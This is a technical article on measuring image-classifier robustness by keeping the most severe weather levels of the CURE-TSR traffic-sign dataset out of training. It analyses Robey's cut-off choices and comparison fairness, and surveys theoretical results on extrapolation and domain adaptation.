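# Withholding the hardest test conditions from training as a measure of classifier robustness

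## Severity levels and what it means to hold some back

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "no parking". It is robust if its accuracy holds up when conditions change, such as when light fades, the lens gets dirty or snow falls. One way to measure robustness is to train the classifier only on mild conditions and then test it on severe ones. For example, a classifier might be trained on pictures of road signs in light snow and tested on pictures taken in a blizzard. Its robustness score is the share of signs it still labels correctly. That score depends both on the quality of the classifier and on the decision to leave blizzards out of its training.

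### Training conditions and test conditions

A classifier learns from a training set of correctly labelled pictures. In standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make its average error on those pictures as low as possible. A low training error proves little, because the classifier may have memorised the pictures. Researchers therefore measure the classifier's accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a separate test set.

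Training and test images usually come from the same pool. For example, someone films Belgian streets in dry weather, extracts the traffic signs, and uses 70% of the footage for training and 30% for testing. The resulting accuracy is a fair estimate only for new signs filmed in the same way. Suppose one classifier relies on the crisp coloured rim that a sign shows in daylight, and another on the shape of the symbol inside. Both might score 98% on the dry-weather test but perform differently in fog, and no number of extra dry-weather pictures would reveal the difference. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise warns that high accuracy on a benchmark does not necessarily carry over to real driving.

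An ordinary test is still some guide to performance under the withheld conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) argues that accuracy inside the training conditions correlates strongly with accuracy outside them, which would mean that a classifier that does better on one test tends to do better on the other. This helps in choosing between classifiers, but it helps less in predicting how many signs the chosen one will misread in a blizzard.

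### Natural variation

Snow can change a picture of a stop sign a great deal, but the sign is still a stop sign. Natural variation is any change of this sort, one that alters the input and leaves the correct label as it was. Haze, lighting and viewing angle are other examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives the idea a mathematical form:

x′ = G(x, δ)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and δ is a "nuisance parameter" that sets how the picture changes. Robey calls G a model of natural variation and admits only functions that preserve the label for every permitted value of δ. For some changes G is a short geometric formula, as when δ is the angle of rotation. No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so for weather Robey trains an image generator on examples of both and uses it as G. Such a generator can be used for data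 augmentation, which adds altered copies of training pictures to the training set.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in an earlier version of the work titled *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, wanted a single G to produce anything from a dusting of snow to a full blizzard as δ varies. A severity scale divides such a range into steps. Level 0 is the clean picture, and each higher level applies the same variation more strongly. Such scales are used for general photos as well as traffic signs. In ImageNet-C, a deliberately corrupted copy of test pictures from the photo collection ImageNet, the corruptions are graded from 1 to 5.

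### The traffic signs of CURE-TSR

Robey's experiments with severity levels use CURE-TSR (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition), a dataset from Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017). It contains 2,206,106 small pictures of 14 types of sign, including stop, yield, no entry and speed limit. Some of the signs come from video that a camera van recorded in Belgium. The rest, the "unreal" signs, come from a virtual city that the team built in Unreal Engine 4, a tool for making video games.

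The weather is artificial in both. The team used Adobe After Effects, a visual-effects program, to add 12 kinds of challenge to its video: rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, two kinds of blur, a dirty lens, loss of colour, sensor noise, and scrambling from faulty video compression. "Real" describes only the street and the sign. The snow is a white glow over the whole frame plus a layer of falling flakes. Snow is also the only challenge that Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, could not find in any of the earlier traffic datasets they inspected.

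Artificial weather makes it much easier to measure the effect of a single condition. In ordinary road footage, several conditions change at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of snow. In CURE-TSR, each cut-out sign has a clean version and five levels of every challenge, for a total of 61 versions (56 for the simulated signs, which have no haze). Judging from the published counts, the 2.2 million pictures were made from about 10,600 real cut-outs and 27,800 simulated ones. Many of these cut-outs show the same sign in successive frames of one video, so the signs and streets are less varied than one would expect from the total number of pictures.

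The team set the levels by eye. Its rules concern how well a person can see signs in the full video frame, and the filter settings followed from that judgement:

| Level | Effect on the visibility of signs | Gaussian blur setting | Noise setting | Opacity of haze layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (clean footage) | – | – | – |
| 1 | No perceptible effect | 5 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | Affects small and distant signs | 10 | 40 | 20% |
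| 3 | Makes small and distant signs difficult to see | 15 | 60 | 30% |
| 4 | Makes small and distant signs challenging to see | 20 | 70 | 40% |
| 5 | Makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see | 25 | 71 | 50% |

The severity numbers are ranks, not quantities. Blur rises in even steps, while noise rises by 20 units between the first two levels and by one unit between the last two. Level 4 snow is not twice as severe as level 2 snow, nor is it necessarily as severe as level 4 haze. The rules also leave much to the judgment of the person choosing the settings, since "difficult" and "challenging" mean nearly the same thing.

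Even the order of the levels does not always match difficulty. The team raised the dirty-lens level by laying more images of dirt over the frame, but the new dirt often missed the sign, so accuracy did not always change with the level. Darkening had little effect on the classifiers that Temel and colleagues tested, because those programs first rescaled the brightness of every picture. The levels also apply only loosely to signs cut out of the frames. The rules for the upper levels concern small and distant signs, but the cut-outs range from 3 by 7 pixels to 206 by 277, so a large sign close to the camera may be quite readable at level 5.

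At the other extreme, some pictures may be unreadable by anyone. Compression errors can shift a sign out of the cut-out, and the team acknowledges that recognition at that location is then impossible. The file is still labelled "stop" because the label belongs to the underlying scene. Such pictures meet the definition of natural variation only formally, and no amount of training data would bring accuracy to 100%.

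### Cut-off, held-back accuracy and shortfall

The cut-off, written k, is the highest severity level that researchers allow into training. A held-back test is an evaluation on levels above the cut-off. Two accuracies and the difference between them then describe what happens at a given level s:

- Held-back accuracy, A(k, s), is the accuracy at level s of a classifier trained only up to level k, where s is above k.
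- Matched accuracy, M(s), is the accuracy at level s of a classifier whose training included level s.
- The shortfall is M(s) − A(k, s), the cost at level s of the missing training data.

Suppose a team trains a classifier on signs at snow levels 0 and 1, so k = 1, and tests it on levels 2 to 5. The team then trains a second classifier of the same design on all six levels and runs the same tests on it. The figures below are invented for this example.

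| Snow level s | Held-back accuracy A(1, s) | Matched accuracy M(s) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 96% | 2 points |
| 3 | 88% | 93% | 5 points |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 12 points |
| 5 | 60% | 81% | 21 points |

At level 5 the first classifier misreads 40 signs in every 100. Training on heavy snow would have prevented 21 of these errors. The second classifier also misreads the other 19, perhaps because the flakes hide the sign or because the design is weak. If matched accuracy at level 5 had been 63%, the same held-back score of 60% would mean that the first classifier already reads nearly every sign its design can read in such snow. Telling these cases apart requires matched accuracy as well as held-back accuracy.

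The accuracy at severity level s, written A(k, s), depends a good deal on k, the highest level included in training. Temel and colleagues trained their first classifiers on 7,292 clean real pictures, so k = 0, and tested them on 3,334 pictures for each challenge and level. In his thesis, Robey sets k = 1 and tests on levels 2 to 5; he regards keeping the harder data out of training as the "most natural" way to measure robustness. The 2020 version of the work uses k = 2 and tests on levels 3 to 5. All three report an accuracy for level 5 snow, but these are A(0, 5), A(1, 5) and A(2, 5) respectively, so a higher figure in one of them may reflect a better method or just a higher cut-off.

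The cut-off has to apply to every model that is trained, including any image generator. If a team kept blizzards away from its classifier but trained a snow generator on them, the generator's pictures would expose the classifier to blizzards. Robey follows this rule in the thesis, where neither the generators nor the classifiers receive anything above level 1. A report of the cut-off should also state which levels had labels. In the 2020 experiments, the cut-off was level 2 for every model, but the labels differed. The generator learned from unlabelled level 0 and level 2 pictures, and the classifier trained with its help had labels only for level 0, while the competing classifiers had labels for both levels.

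For matched accuracy, the training and test pictures share the same conditions but must be different pictures, because a classifier tested on its own training pictures could succeed from memory. CURE-TSR guards against this through its parent video collection, CURE-TSD. Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, divided that collection by source video, so every snowy version of a street falls on the same side of the split as the clean version. M(s) also depends on what else the training set contains. Adding level 5 pictures makes the set larger as well as harder, and swapping them in for clean pictures leaves fewer clean ones. A careful comparison states which the team did and keeps the rest of the training the same. The shortfall can be negative if the severe pictures are less useful for training than the ones they replaced.

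Every held-back test, as defined here, requires extrapolation, because it lies above the cut-off and so outside the range of conditions seen in training. A test at an unfamiliar level can instead require interpolation, if the level falls between conditions that training included. In the 2020 experiments, for example, the competing classifiers saw levels 0 and 2, so a test at level 1 would have been interpolation. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained some classifiers on clean CURE-TSR signs and artificially altered copies at level 2, and others on clean signs and copies at level 5, then tested both groups on all levels. The first group had to extrapolate to levels 3 to 5. The second had only to interpolate, at levels 1 to 4, because its training included the highest level on the scale.

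Holding back the highest severity levels tests a classifier on harder conditions only if those levels are harder to classify. For example, an image with level 5 lens dirt is no harder than one at level 1 if the dirt leaves the sign uncovered.

### Levels, kinds and sources

A severity cut-off withholds the highest levels of one kind of variation from training. For example, a classifier trained on lighter snow is tested on heavier snow. Researchers can also test outside the training conditions in two other ways, and the results of each mean something different.

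Researchers can hold back a whole kind of variation, for instance by training on rain and blur and testing on haze. The classifier then has no mild version to learn from, so its success depends on what the kinds have in common. This happened by accident with CURE-TSR, when Temel and colleagues added simulated signs to their training set. Those signs included every challenge except haze, yet accuracy on hazy real signs rose for nearly every classifier. They attribute this to their haze effect, which reuses the smoothing and exposure filters behind the blur and overexposure effects. Anyone who holds back a kind has to ask how different it is from the remaining kinds, because kinds with different names can share components.

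The other alternative is to hold back a whole source of data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes that occur in practice, includes tissue images from five hospitals. Each image is a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node, and the classifier decides whether it contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, which consists of 302,436 patches from 30 slides, according to *Accuracy on the Line*. A further 33,560 patches from the same slides form the ordinary test, and 85,054 patches from a fourth hospital form the test outside the training conditions. The fifth hospital is used for validation, when researchers choose between versions of a classifier before the final test.

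Hospitals differ in several ways at once, including how they stain tissue and which scanners they use, and these differences have no order of severity. There is no level 1 of the fifth hospital to train on, so k and s are undefined. A drop in accuracy shows that something about the new hospital matters, but not what. Studies can also differ in which conditions they count as familiar. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trained on two of the three training hospitals and took its "in-distribution" results, meant to represent familiar conditions, from the third.

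## The argument for keeping the hardest levels out of training

At the end of his severity experiments, Robey concedes that every classifier would "undoubtedly" have scored higher with training pictures from levels 2 to 5, which means that M(s) is higher than the A(1, s) he reports. He still considers removing those pictures the "most natural way" to measure robustness. He leaves it to future work to measure the shortfall by comparing his classifiers with ones trained directly on the harder data.

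The "undoubtedly" claim predicts the direction of the change, not its size. Suppose that, after training up to level 1, method P reads 72% of signs at level 5 and method Q reads 66%. If training on blizzard pictures added 10 points to each, P would stay ahead. If it added 6 points to P and 18 to Q, Q would win by 84% to 78%. Anyone who can get blizzard pictures needs the postponed comparison to know which method to use.

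Robey and colleagues had already used the same cut-off, and the same passage word for word, in the paper they released in May 2020. Their November 2020 revision included the experiments with k = 2 and justified the cut-off differently, on the grounds that teams often have pictures of light snow but pictures of blizzards are hard to collect. The thesis reused the May text, so its promise of future work was already four years old when the thesis appeared.

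Robey does not explain why the procedure is the most natural one. Three possible reasons are that severe data is difficult to collect, that every method should have access to the same data, and that a score should reflect the training method rather than the data. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they support different experiments.

### Scarcity of severe data

A carmaker that films Belgian roads for a year will collect many hours of drizzle and perhaps no blizzards. If it has to release a classifier trained on that footage, the classifier will be used in conditions missing from its training data. Accuracy on test conditions withheld from training estimates how well it will perform in such unseen conditions.

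In CURE-TSR, however, the snow is artificial, so level 5 takes about as much work to make as level 1. In November 2020, Robey and colleagues also used the open-source code behind ImageNet-C to make four difficult new test sets, each combining two conditions, such as brightness and fog. They describe artificial variation as a proxy for natural variation that is hard to find, which is reasonable. But a team that can add heavy snow to test pictures can add it to training pictures too, so scarcity justifies the experiment only as a rehearsal for a case where nobody can film or simulate the severe condition.

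Even with real weather, the team needs some labelled pictures of severe conditions for the test. If it has 200 blizzard pictures and the classifier reads 70% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. Moving half of the pictures into training would widen the margin to about 9 points, and 100 pictures may be too few to teach the classifier much, so it makes sense to keep all 200 for the test. With 20,000 pictures of different signs, however, the team could train on 16,000 and still measure accuracy to within 1.5 points.

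If a team withholds the hardest levels because data for them is scarce, scarcity should also determine the cut-off. The team should train on every level it has, which puts k just below the first level it cannot obtain. Robey and colleagues could obtain every level of their dataset, but they used k = 1 in May and k = 2 in November.

### Equal access for every method

If one team trains on blizzards and its rival does not, a blizzard test cannot show which team has the better method. Using the same cut-off for every team solves this problem. But k = 5, which gives every method all the data, treats them as equally as k = 1 does, so equal access is not a reason to set the cut-off low.

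The same argument is a reason to apply the cut-off to image generators. Robey does this in the severity experiments, but not in another experiment in the same chapter, which used SVHN, a collection of house-number photos. The classifiers trained on photos of medium brightness and were tested on dark ones they had not seen, but the generator had learned from photos of every brightness. Standard training scored 55.8%, and the best classifier trained with the generator scored 77.5%. Some of this 22-point gap may be due to the generator's access to dark photos.

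### Credit for the method

A classifier trained on thousands of blizzard pictures may read signs in blizzards simply because it has seen so many. If those pictures are left out of training, any advantage one method has over another at level 5 must come from what it does with the milder ones, so the test measures how well the method extrapolates. This is the best of the three reasons for a low cut-off, because only this one requires leaving out the severe data even when it is cheap to collect.

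Withholding the hardest levels from training means the test doesn't measure how well a method learns from severe data. A team that will have such data when it builds its real classifier would want to know this.

Method and data are also hard to separate when a method makes its own data. Robey and colleagues proposed three ways of training with a generator. Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA) adds randomly altered copies of each picture. Model-based Robust Training (MRT) draws several sets of random alterations for each batch, keeps the set on which the classifier does worst, and trains on the resulting copies along with the originals. Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT) searches for difficult alterations by following the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest.

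In November 2020 the team compared these methods on SVHN, training the classifiers on dark photos and testing them on bright ones. The generator had learned from both dark and bright unlabelled photos. The last row of the table gives results for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation (ADDA), an existing method that adjusts a classifier to new conditions using unlabelled photos from those conditions.

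| Training method | Unlabelled bright photos | Accuracy on bright photos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 30.5% |
| MDA | Yes, through the generator | 69.5% |
| MRT | Yes, through the generator | 70.9% |
| ADDA | Yes | 60.1% |

MRT beat standard training by 40 points, but MDA achieved nearly all of that improvement without searching for difficult pictures, so most of the gain came from the generated pictures. MRT led ADDA, which had the same unlabelled photos, by only 11 points. However, unlabelled data does not help every method that receives it. When the team repeated the experiment with low and high contrast, ADDA scored 54.6%, slightly below standard training at 55.9%, while MRT reached 74.3%.

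### What must be equal for results to be comparable

Two held-back scores at the same level are comparable as scores of training methods only if the following are the same:

- **Labelled data.** The classifiers should train on the same pictures with the same labels. Matching the highest severity level is not enough if one training set is ten times larger.
- **Unlabelled data.** A generator can learn what heavy snow looks like from pictures that nobody has labelled.
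- **Augmentation.** Ordinary photo edits can reproduce part of a severe condition. For instance, blurring and brightening a picture gives something close to CURE-TSR's haze.
- **Pretraining.** Many classifiers start from a network that has already trained on a large collection of other pictures. If that collection includes blizzards, the cut-off applies only to the last stage of training.
- **Architecture.** A larger or differently arranged network may do better in snow under any training method.
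- **Tuning.** Each method should get a similar number of attempts at finding good settings, and the researchers should choose among them using the same data.

Knowing the test conditions in advance also helps. Someone who knows that the test will involve snow can build a snow generator, while a general-purpose method has no such preparation. Robey concedes a version of this point when he notes that the methods he compares against were not designed for natural variation, and that readers should view the comparison in that light.

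The severity experiments of November 2020 meet some of these conditions. Every classifier used the same small network, with two convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and two further layers that combine those patterns. All the training pictures came from levels 0 and 2, but only the competing classifiers had labels for level 2. MRT had to rely on its generator for that level.

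Robey and colleagues call this comparison unfair to their own method, MRT, which does get fewer labels. But the generator makes up for much of the disadvantage. It can turn a clean stop sign into a snowy one that keeps the same label, so MRT gets labelled snowy pictures without anyone having to label them. MRT also gets many versions of each sign, whereas the competing classifiers see only the snow in the dataset. MRT's lead at levels 3 to 5 cannot come from extra labels or from pictures above the cut-off. It could come from the variety of the generated snow, the search for difficult versions, or both. Standard training on the same generated pictures would separate these explanations, and a run of MRT with the level 2 labels added would show how much the missing labels lower its accuracy.

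The thesis has a simpler design. Robey trained all the classifiers on the same level 0 and level 1 pictures as the generator. This gave the methods more equal access to data than in November, though only the new methods had a generator built for the tested condition.

### Choosing settings without the hard levels

Every training method has settings that researchers choose, such as how long to train and how strongly to alter the pictures. Normally they try several values and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test pictures. In a held-back test, it is unclear which severity levels the validation set should include.

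If the validation set includes level 5, information about level 5 leaks into the classifier. A team that tries 40 settings and keeps the one with the best score on level 5 blizzard pictures has used the labels of those pictures, even though the classifier never trained on them. If the validation set includes only mild levels, the team may choose a setting that does worse at level 5. Suppose one setting gives 97.0% at level 1 and 62% at level 5, while another gives 96.8% and 74%. Validation at level 1 favours the first setting by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and choosing it lowers accuracy at level 5 by 12 points.

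Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), studied this problem for classifiers that must work on unfamiliar sources of data. They argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Robey uses three such rules in the chapters of his thesis on unfamiliar sources, and each has a counterpart for severity levels:

| Rule in the thesis | Where Robey uses it | Counterpart for snow with k = 1 |
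|---|---|---|
| Validate on separate pictures from the training sources | DomainBed, a suite of tests on unfamiliar sources | Choose settings by accuracy at levels 0 and 1 |
| Leave out one training source at a time and validate on it | Coloured digits, and PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | Train on level 0 and choose by accuracy at level 1 |
| Validate on an unfamiliar source that is not the test source | Tumour images and satellite images from WILDS | Choose by accuracy at level 2, then test only on levels 3 to 5 |

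Validating at levels 0 and 1 leaks no information from the withheld levels, but it gives the least guidance about blizzards. Training on level 0 alone and validating at level 1 tests extrapolation, though a single step is a poor guide to performance at level 5. A higher cut-off would allow a test across more levels, so a low cut-off makes it harder to tune the classifier without using the withheld levels. Validating at level 2 probably gives better guidance, but researchers should then report that level 2 influenced the classifier.

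The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In another SVHN brightness experiment, Robey and colleagues varied one setting of MAT, the number of search steps. Accuracy fell from 81.9% with one step to 75.6% with five. Varying the equivalent settings of MRT and MDA changed accuracy by only about 2 points. Ten steps, which the team used for MAT in most of its experiments, scored 75.7%, so the team evidently did not just pick the setting that did best on this test.

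Competing methods need as much care. In the same paper, the team trained classifiers on 50 ImageNet categories and tested them on ImageNet-C. They ran one competing method, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image edits, with its default settings. It scored 1.1% on snow, 0.7% on contrast and 0.6% on brightness, all below the 2% expected from random guessing. But it scored about 29% on both fog and frost, well above standard training, so the three lowest scores look more like a fault in the runs than a weakness of the method.

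Another competing method, projected gradient descent (PGD), trains on tiny changes to the pixels that make the classifier's error as large as possible. In the thesis chapter on natural variation, Robey allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the November 2020 paper, the limit was 8/255, or about 0.03. Elsewhere in the thesis, he used 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for small colour photos. The larger limit may have lowered PGD's scores on traffic signs, and a reader who sees only the final scores would attribute the result to the method.

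### Robust methods and robust classifiers

A training method is a procedure, and a classifier is what the procedure produces from a particular set of data. Write T for the method, Dₖ for the training pictures up to level k, and f for the resulting classifier, so that f = T(Dₖ). Held-back accuracy is then

A(k, s) = accuracy of T(Dₖ) at level s

Researchers who compare methods keep Dₖ fixed and change T, so they treat robustness as a property of T, namely how well it copes with conditions missing from its data. For someone who has to put a classifier f on the road, robustness is how well f reads signs in a blizzard, whether that comes from a clever method or a large supply of blizzard pictures.

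These meanings of robustness can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a classifier trained on mild snow correctly identifies 70% of signs in a blizzard, and another trained on blizzards identifies 85%. The second is safer to use. But if robustness means only success under conditions missing from training, the second classifier has no robustness score for blizzards.

Robey's own training objective uses the broader meaning. His generator-based methods approximate a solution to

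min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

Here w is the classifier's internal numbers, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. For each picture x, the inner step finds the alteration δ, within a permitted set Δ, that makes the loss largest. The outer step adjusts w to reduce the average (E) of these worst losses. The classifier therefore trains on the hardest variation that G can produce, and Robey's stated goal is high accuracy on pictures with that same variation. So in this part of the chapter, a classifier can be robust to something it trained on. Holding back the severe levels is a natural way to judge how far a method extrapolates, but even as the thesis uses the term, it is not the only natural way to measure robustness.

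The score on withheld conditions underestimates how well a classifier will perform in use if the final version will train on the severe data that the experiment withheld. It can overestimate performance if conditions on the road are worse than those in the test, for example because snow, darkness and a dirty lens occur together.

### The radar vocabulary of the 1990s

Military engineers met similar problems in automatic target recognition, which uses software to identify vehicles and other targets in sensor images. According to Zelnio, Garber and colleagues, the field had solved the problem only where training conditions fully represented test conditions.

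The US programme MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) tried to overcome this with a recogniser for radar images that used predictive models. The recogniser predicts how a particular target would look in particular circumstances and compares the prediction with the image. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a system comparing images with stored examples can handle only the scenarios in its store, whereas a predictive model can adjust to a new scenario without retraining. A system could therefore be built to handle a condition that was missing from its training data.

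Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, divided everything that affects a radar image into three groups. Class factors, such as the type of target, are what the system tries to determine. Known factors, such as the angle of the radar, are available to the system. Noise factors, such as a dent in a vehicle, are unknown, and the system does not try to determine them. Snow on a road sign would usually be a noise factor. Ross and colleagues called a feature of the image robust if it was not very sensitive to noise factors. This definition does not require the noise to be absent from training, so it is closer to the robustness of a classifier in use than to the "most natural" measure. They also wanted separate evaluations of a feature, the software that extracts it and the contractor that writes the software,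 which is loosely similar to separating a classifier from its training method.

Two years later, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed four terms for performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. They wanted evaluators to consider explicitly how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions that the system models. Conditions in actual operation may differ from all three. Ross and Mossing (1999) report in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that extensibility was still in use after three years of independent MSTAR evaluations.

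The same comparison of conditions separates experiments that Robey and colleagues describe with the single word "robustness":

| Experiment | Labelled training data | Conditions the generator learned | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, snow | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 to 5 |
| November 2020, snow | Level 0 for MRT; levels 0 and 2 for competitors | Levels 0 and 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
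| November 2020, house numbers | Dark photos | Dark and bright photos | Bright photos |

Both snow experiments test on conditions that neither the classifiers nor the generator was trained on. The house-number experiment tests on conditions that are missing from the labelled training data but that the generator learned to produce. MRT's 71% on bright house numbers is therefore evidence that the generator can make up for missing labels, but not that the classifier could recognise a sign in snow heavier than any in the generator's training data.

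## What theory says about conditions absent from training

For any classifier f, we can define a second one, g, that gives the same label as f on every picture up to snow level 1 and a different label on every picture above it. If the training set stops at level 1, f and g make the same errors on it and on any test made of equally mild pictures. But if f classifies 90% of signs correctly at level 5, g classifies at most 10% correctly. Mild data alone therefore can't guarantee any level of accuracy on severe data. If a training algorithm produces f rather than g, the cause is something other than the data, such as the network's design or an assumption the researchers built into it.

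Collecting more mild pictures helps only if the candidates differ at least slightly on them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a number on this for the task of predicting a quantity from noisy measurements. Suppose one of two processes produced the data, and their predictions typically differ by ε inside the training range. With n measurements and noise of standard deviation σ, any procedure for choosing between the two has, for at least one of them, a probability of being right of at most

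Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives 50% at zero. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the success rate is at most 54% after 100 measurements and 84% after 10,000. If ε is exactly zero, as with f and g, the limit stays at 50% regardless of the number of measurements. Measurements from outside the training range are far more informative. If the two processes differ by 0.5 there, 16 measurements are enough to choose correctly about 98% of the time.

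The same team trained a small neural network to predict sin(x) from x, using values between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% inside that range and 156% between π and 3π. When the network received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs practically contain the answer. The experiment shows that the researchers had to supply the knowledge that the curve repeats. In a less extreme case, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that networks did poorly on masses and distances outside their training data until researchers combined these quantities into a new input. The new input added no information, but it left the networks with only a linear relation to learn.

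The brightness rescaling in Temel and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers helped in a similar way, by bringing dark signs back into the range of ordinary ones.

A classifier can perform well on inputs outside the range of its training data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) repeats an observation from earlier work that when inputs have very many dimensions, as pictures do, most test points lie outside the region that the training points enclose. By that standard, even an ordinary dry-weather test involves extrapolation, and classifiers often pass it. Their performance in new conditions depends on whether the patterns they rely on still hold there.

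### An impossibility result

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this problem remains even for a learner with more information than a held-back test allows. In domain adaptation, a learner gets labelled examples from one set of conditions and unlabelled examples from the conditions in which it will have to work. For road signs, that could mean labelled pictures in light snow plus any number of blizzard pictures without labels. Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions that might make success possible:

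- **Covariate shift.** A given picture has the same probability of each label in training and in testing.
- **Similar inputs.** The unlabelled pictures from the two conditions are close to each other, by a measure that depends on the type of classifier in use.
- **A good joint classifier.** Among the classifiers the learner can choose from, at least one has a low error in both conditions.

Covariate shift and similar inputs together do not guarantee low error on the test condition, and neither do covariate shift and a good joint classifier. In each case there are problems with two possible labels where, for any learner and any number of examples, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of 50% or more on the test condition with probability at least one half. An error of 50% is no better than tossing a coin.

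The proof uses a pair of labelling rules, like f and g, that agree on every training example and disagree on every test example. The learner receives the same data under either rule, so it cannot distinguish between them. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

In one of their examples, the two conditions are very close. Training points and test points alternate along a line, with a tiny gap between neighbours. All the training points have label 0 and all the test points have label 1. The learner may only cut the line once and assign one label to each side. One cut labels every training point correctly and another labels every test point correctly, but the cut that works for training mislabels nearly every test point.

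Blizzard pictures look quite different from pictures in light snow, so the result about the good joint classifier is more relevant here. A good joint classifier exists if some network can read signs in both light snow and blizzards, which high matched accuracy would show. By the theorem, training on mild pictures can fail to find such a network even when one exists, so high M(s) is no evidence of high A(k, s).

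This is a worst-case result, which assumes the labelling rule least favourable to the learner. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They also recall an earlier proof that adaptation succeeds, even with standard training, when the two domains have similar inputs and one classifier does well on both. A good score on the held-back conditions is therefore possible, but it depends on a relation between mild and severe pictures that cannot be determined from the labels.

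Robey's image generator, G, is one way to supply that relation. If G can produce realistic blizzard pictures, the labels they inherit are evidence against g. But if the generator's training data has the same cut-off, any heavier snow it produces is an extrapolation and may not resemble a blizzard.

Including even a few labelled pictures of severe conditions in training changes what theory can guarantee. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, describe the standard guarantee that test error is at most the training error multiplied by the largest ratio of how common any input is in testing to how common it is in training. Suppose blizzard pictures make up 1% of the training distribution and the whole of the test. The ratio is 100, so an error of 0.2% across the training conditions guarantees an error of at most 20% in blizzards.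 This guarantee is weak, but it disappears entirely if training includes no blizzards, because the ratio is then infinite.

### When extrapolation is possible

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved that certain nonlinear models can work in unfamiliar conditions. Their result needs three assumptions:

- The model is a sum, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, in which each term can have any shape but depends on only one feature, or on one group of features.
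- Each feature on its own is distributed in much the same way in training and testing. The combinations of features may change a great deal.
- The covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost predictable from the others. Otherwise the training data could not show which feature contributes what.

Suppose a score is the sum of one term for snow, which is light or heavy, and one for lighting, which is day or night. Training includes light snow by day (score 5), heavy snow by day (score 3) and light snow at night (score 4). Heavy snow lowers the score by 2 and night lowers it by 1, so heavy snow at night must score 2, although training never included that combination.

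If training contains no heavy snow at all, its effect cannot be calculated from any sum. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses a graph to describe Dong and Ma's condition for extrapolating with discrete features like these. Each point is a value of a feature, and a line joins two values that appear together in training. Extrapolation is possible if the lines connect all the points. They do in the example above, but a severity cut-off leaves "heavy snow" with no lines. Dong and Ma's guarantee therefore covers new combinations of familiar values but not a severity level missing from training.

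The guarantee might still apply if the features are properties of the picture rather than the snow level. A blizzard lowers contrast, raises brightness and blurs edges, and a training set with haze and overexposure may already contain each of these values separately. But the guarantee would then require the classifier's score to be a sum of separate effects, which is a strong assumption about a deep network. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized".

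Where the assumptions hold, training can require only a small fraction of the possible combinations. For noise-free sums, *Compositional Risk Minimization* shows how many random combinations are enough to predict all the rest. With m features of d values each, that number grows in proportion to md + d log d, while the number of possible combinations is dᵐ. Five kinds of weather with six levels each have 7,776 combinations, but md + d log d is only about 41. The number needed is some constant multiple of 41.

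Predicting beyond the range of a single feature requires a different assumption. *Engression* (2023) proposes a method that predicts the whole range of likely outcomes instead of only their average. According to Aguilar and colleagues, it assumes that the true relation always increases or always decreases, and that the noise is "pre-additive", meaning that it is added to the input before the relation applies. If a sensor records snow as level 2 when it is sometimes 2.5, the outcomes at "level 2" already contain some information about heavier snow. That could justify predictions slightly beyond the cut-off, but it is less clear that it could justify using data from light snow to predict outcomes in a blizzard.

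### Splitting the drop in accuracy

Researchers often report how far accuracy falls between clean pictures and severe ones. Write A(k, 0) for the accuracy on clean pictures of the classifier trained up to level k. The observed drop is A(k, 0) − A(k, s). Adding and subtracting the matched accuracy M(s) changes nothing, so

A(k, 0) − A(k, s) = [A(k, 0) − M(s)] + [M(s) − A(k, s)]

The first bracketed expression is the difficulty of the condition, which is the accuracy lost even when training includes level s. The second is the shortfall. A held-back test measures A(k, 0) and A(k, s), so it gives only the sum of difficulty and shortfall. Some robustness scores use a reference classifier to separate the two.

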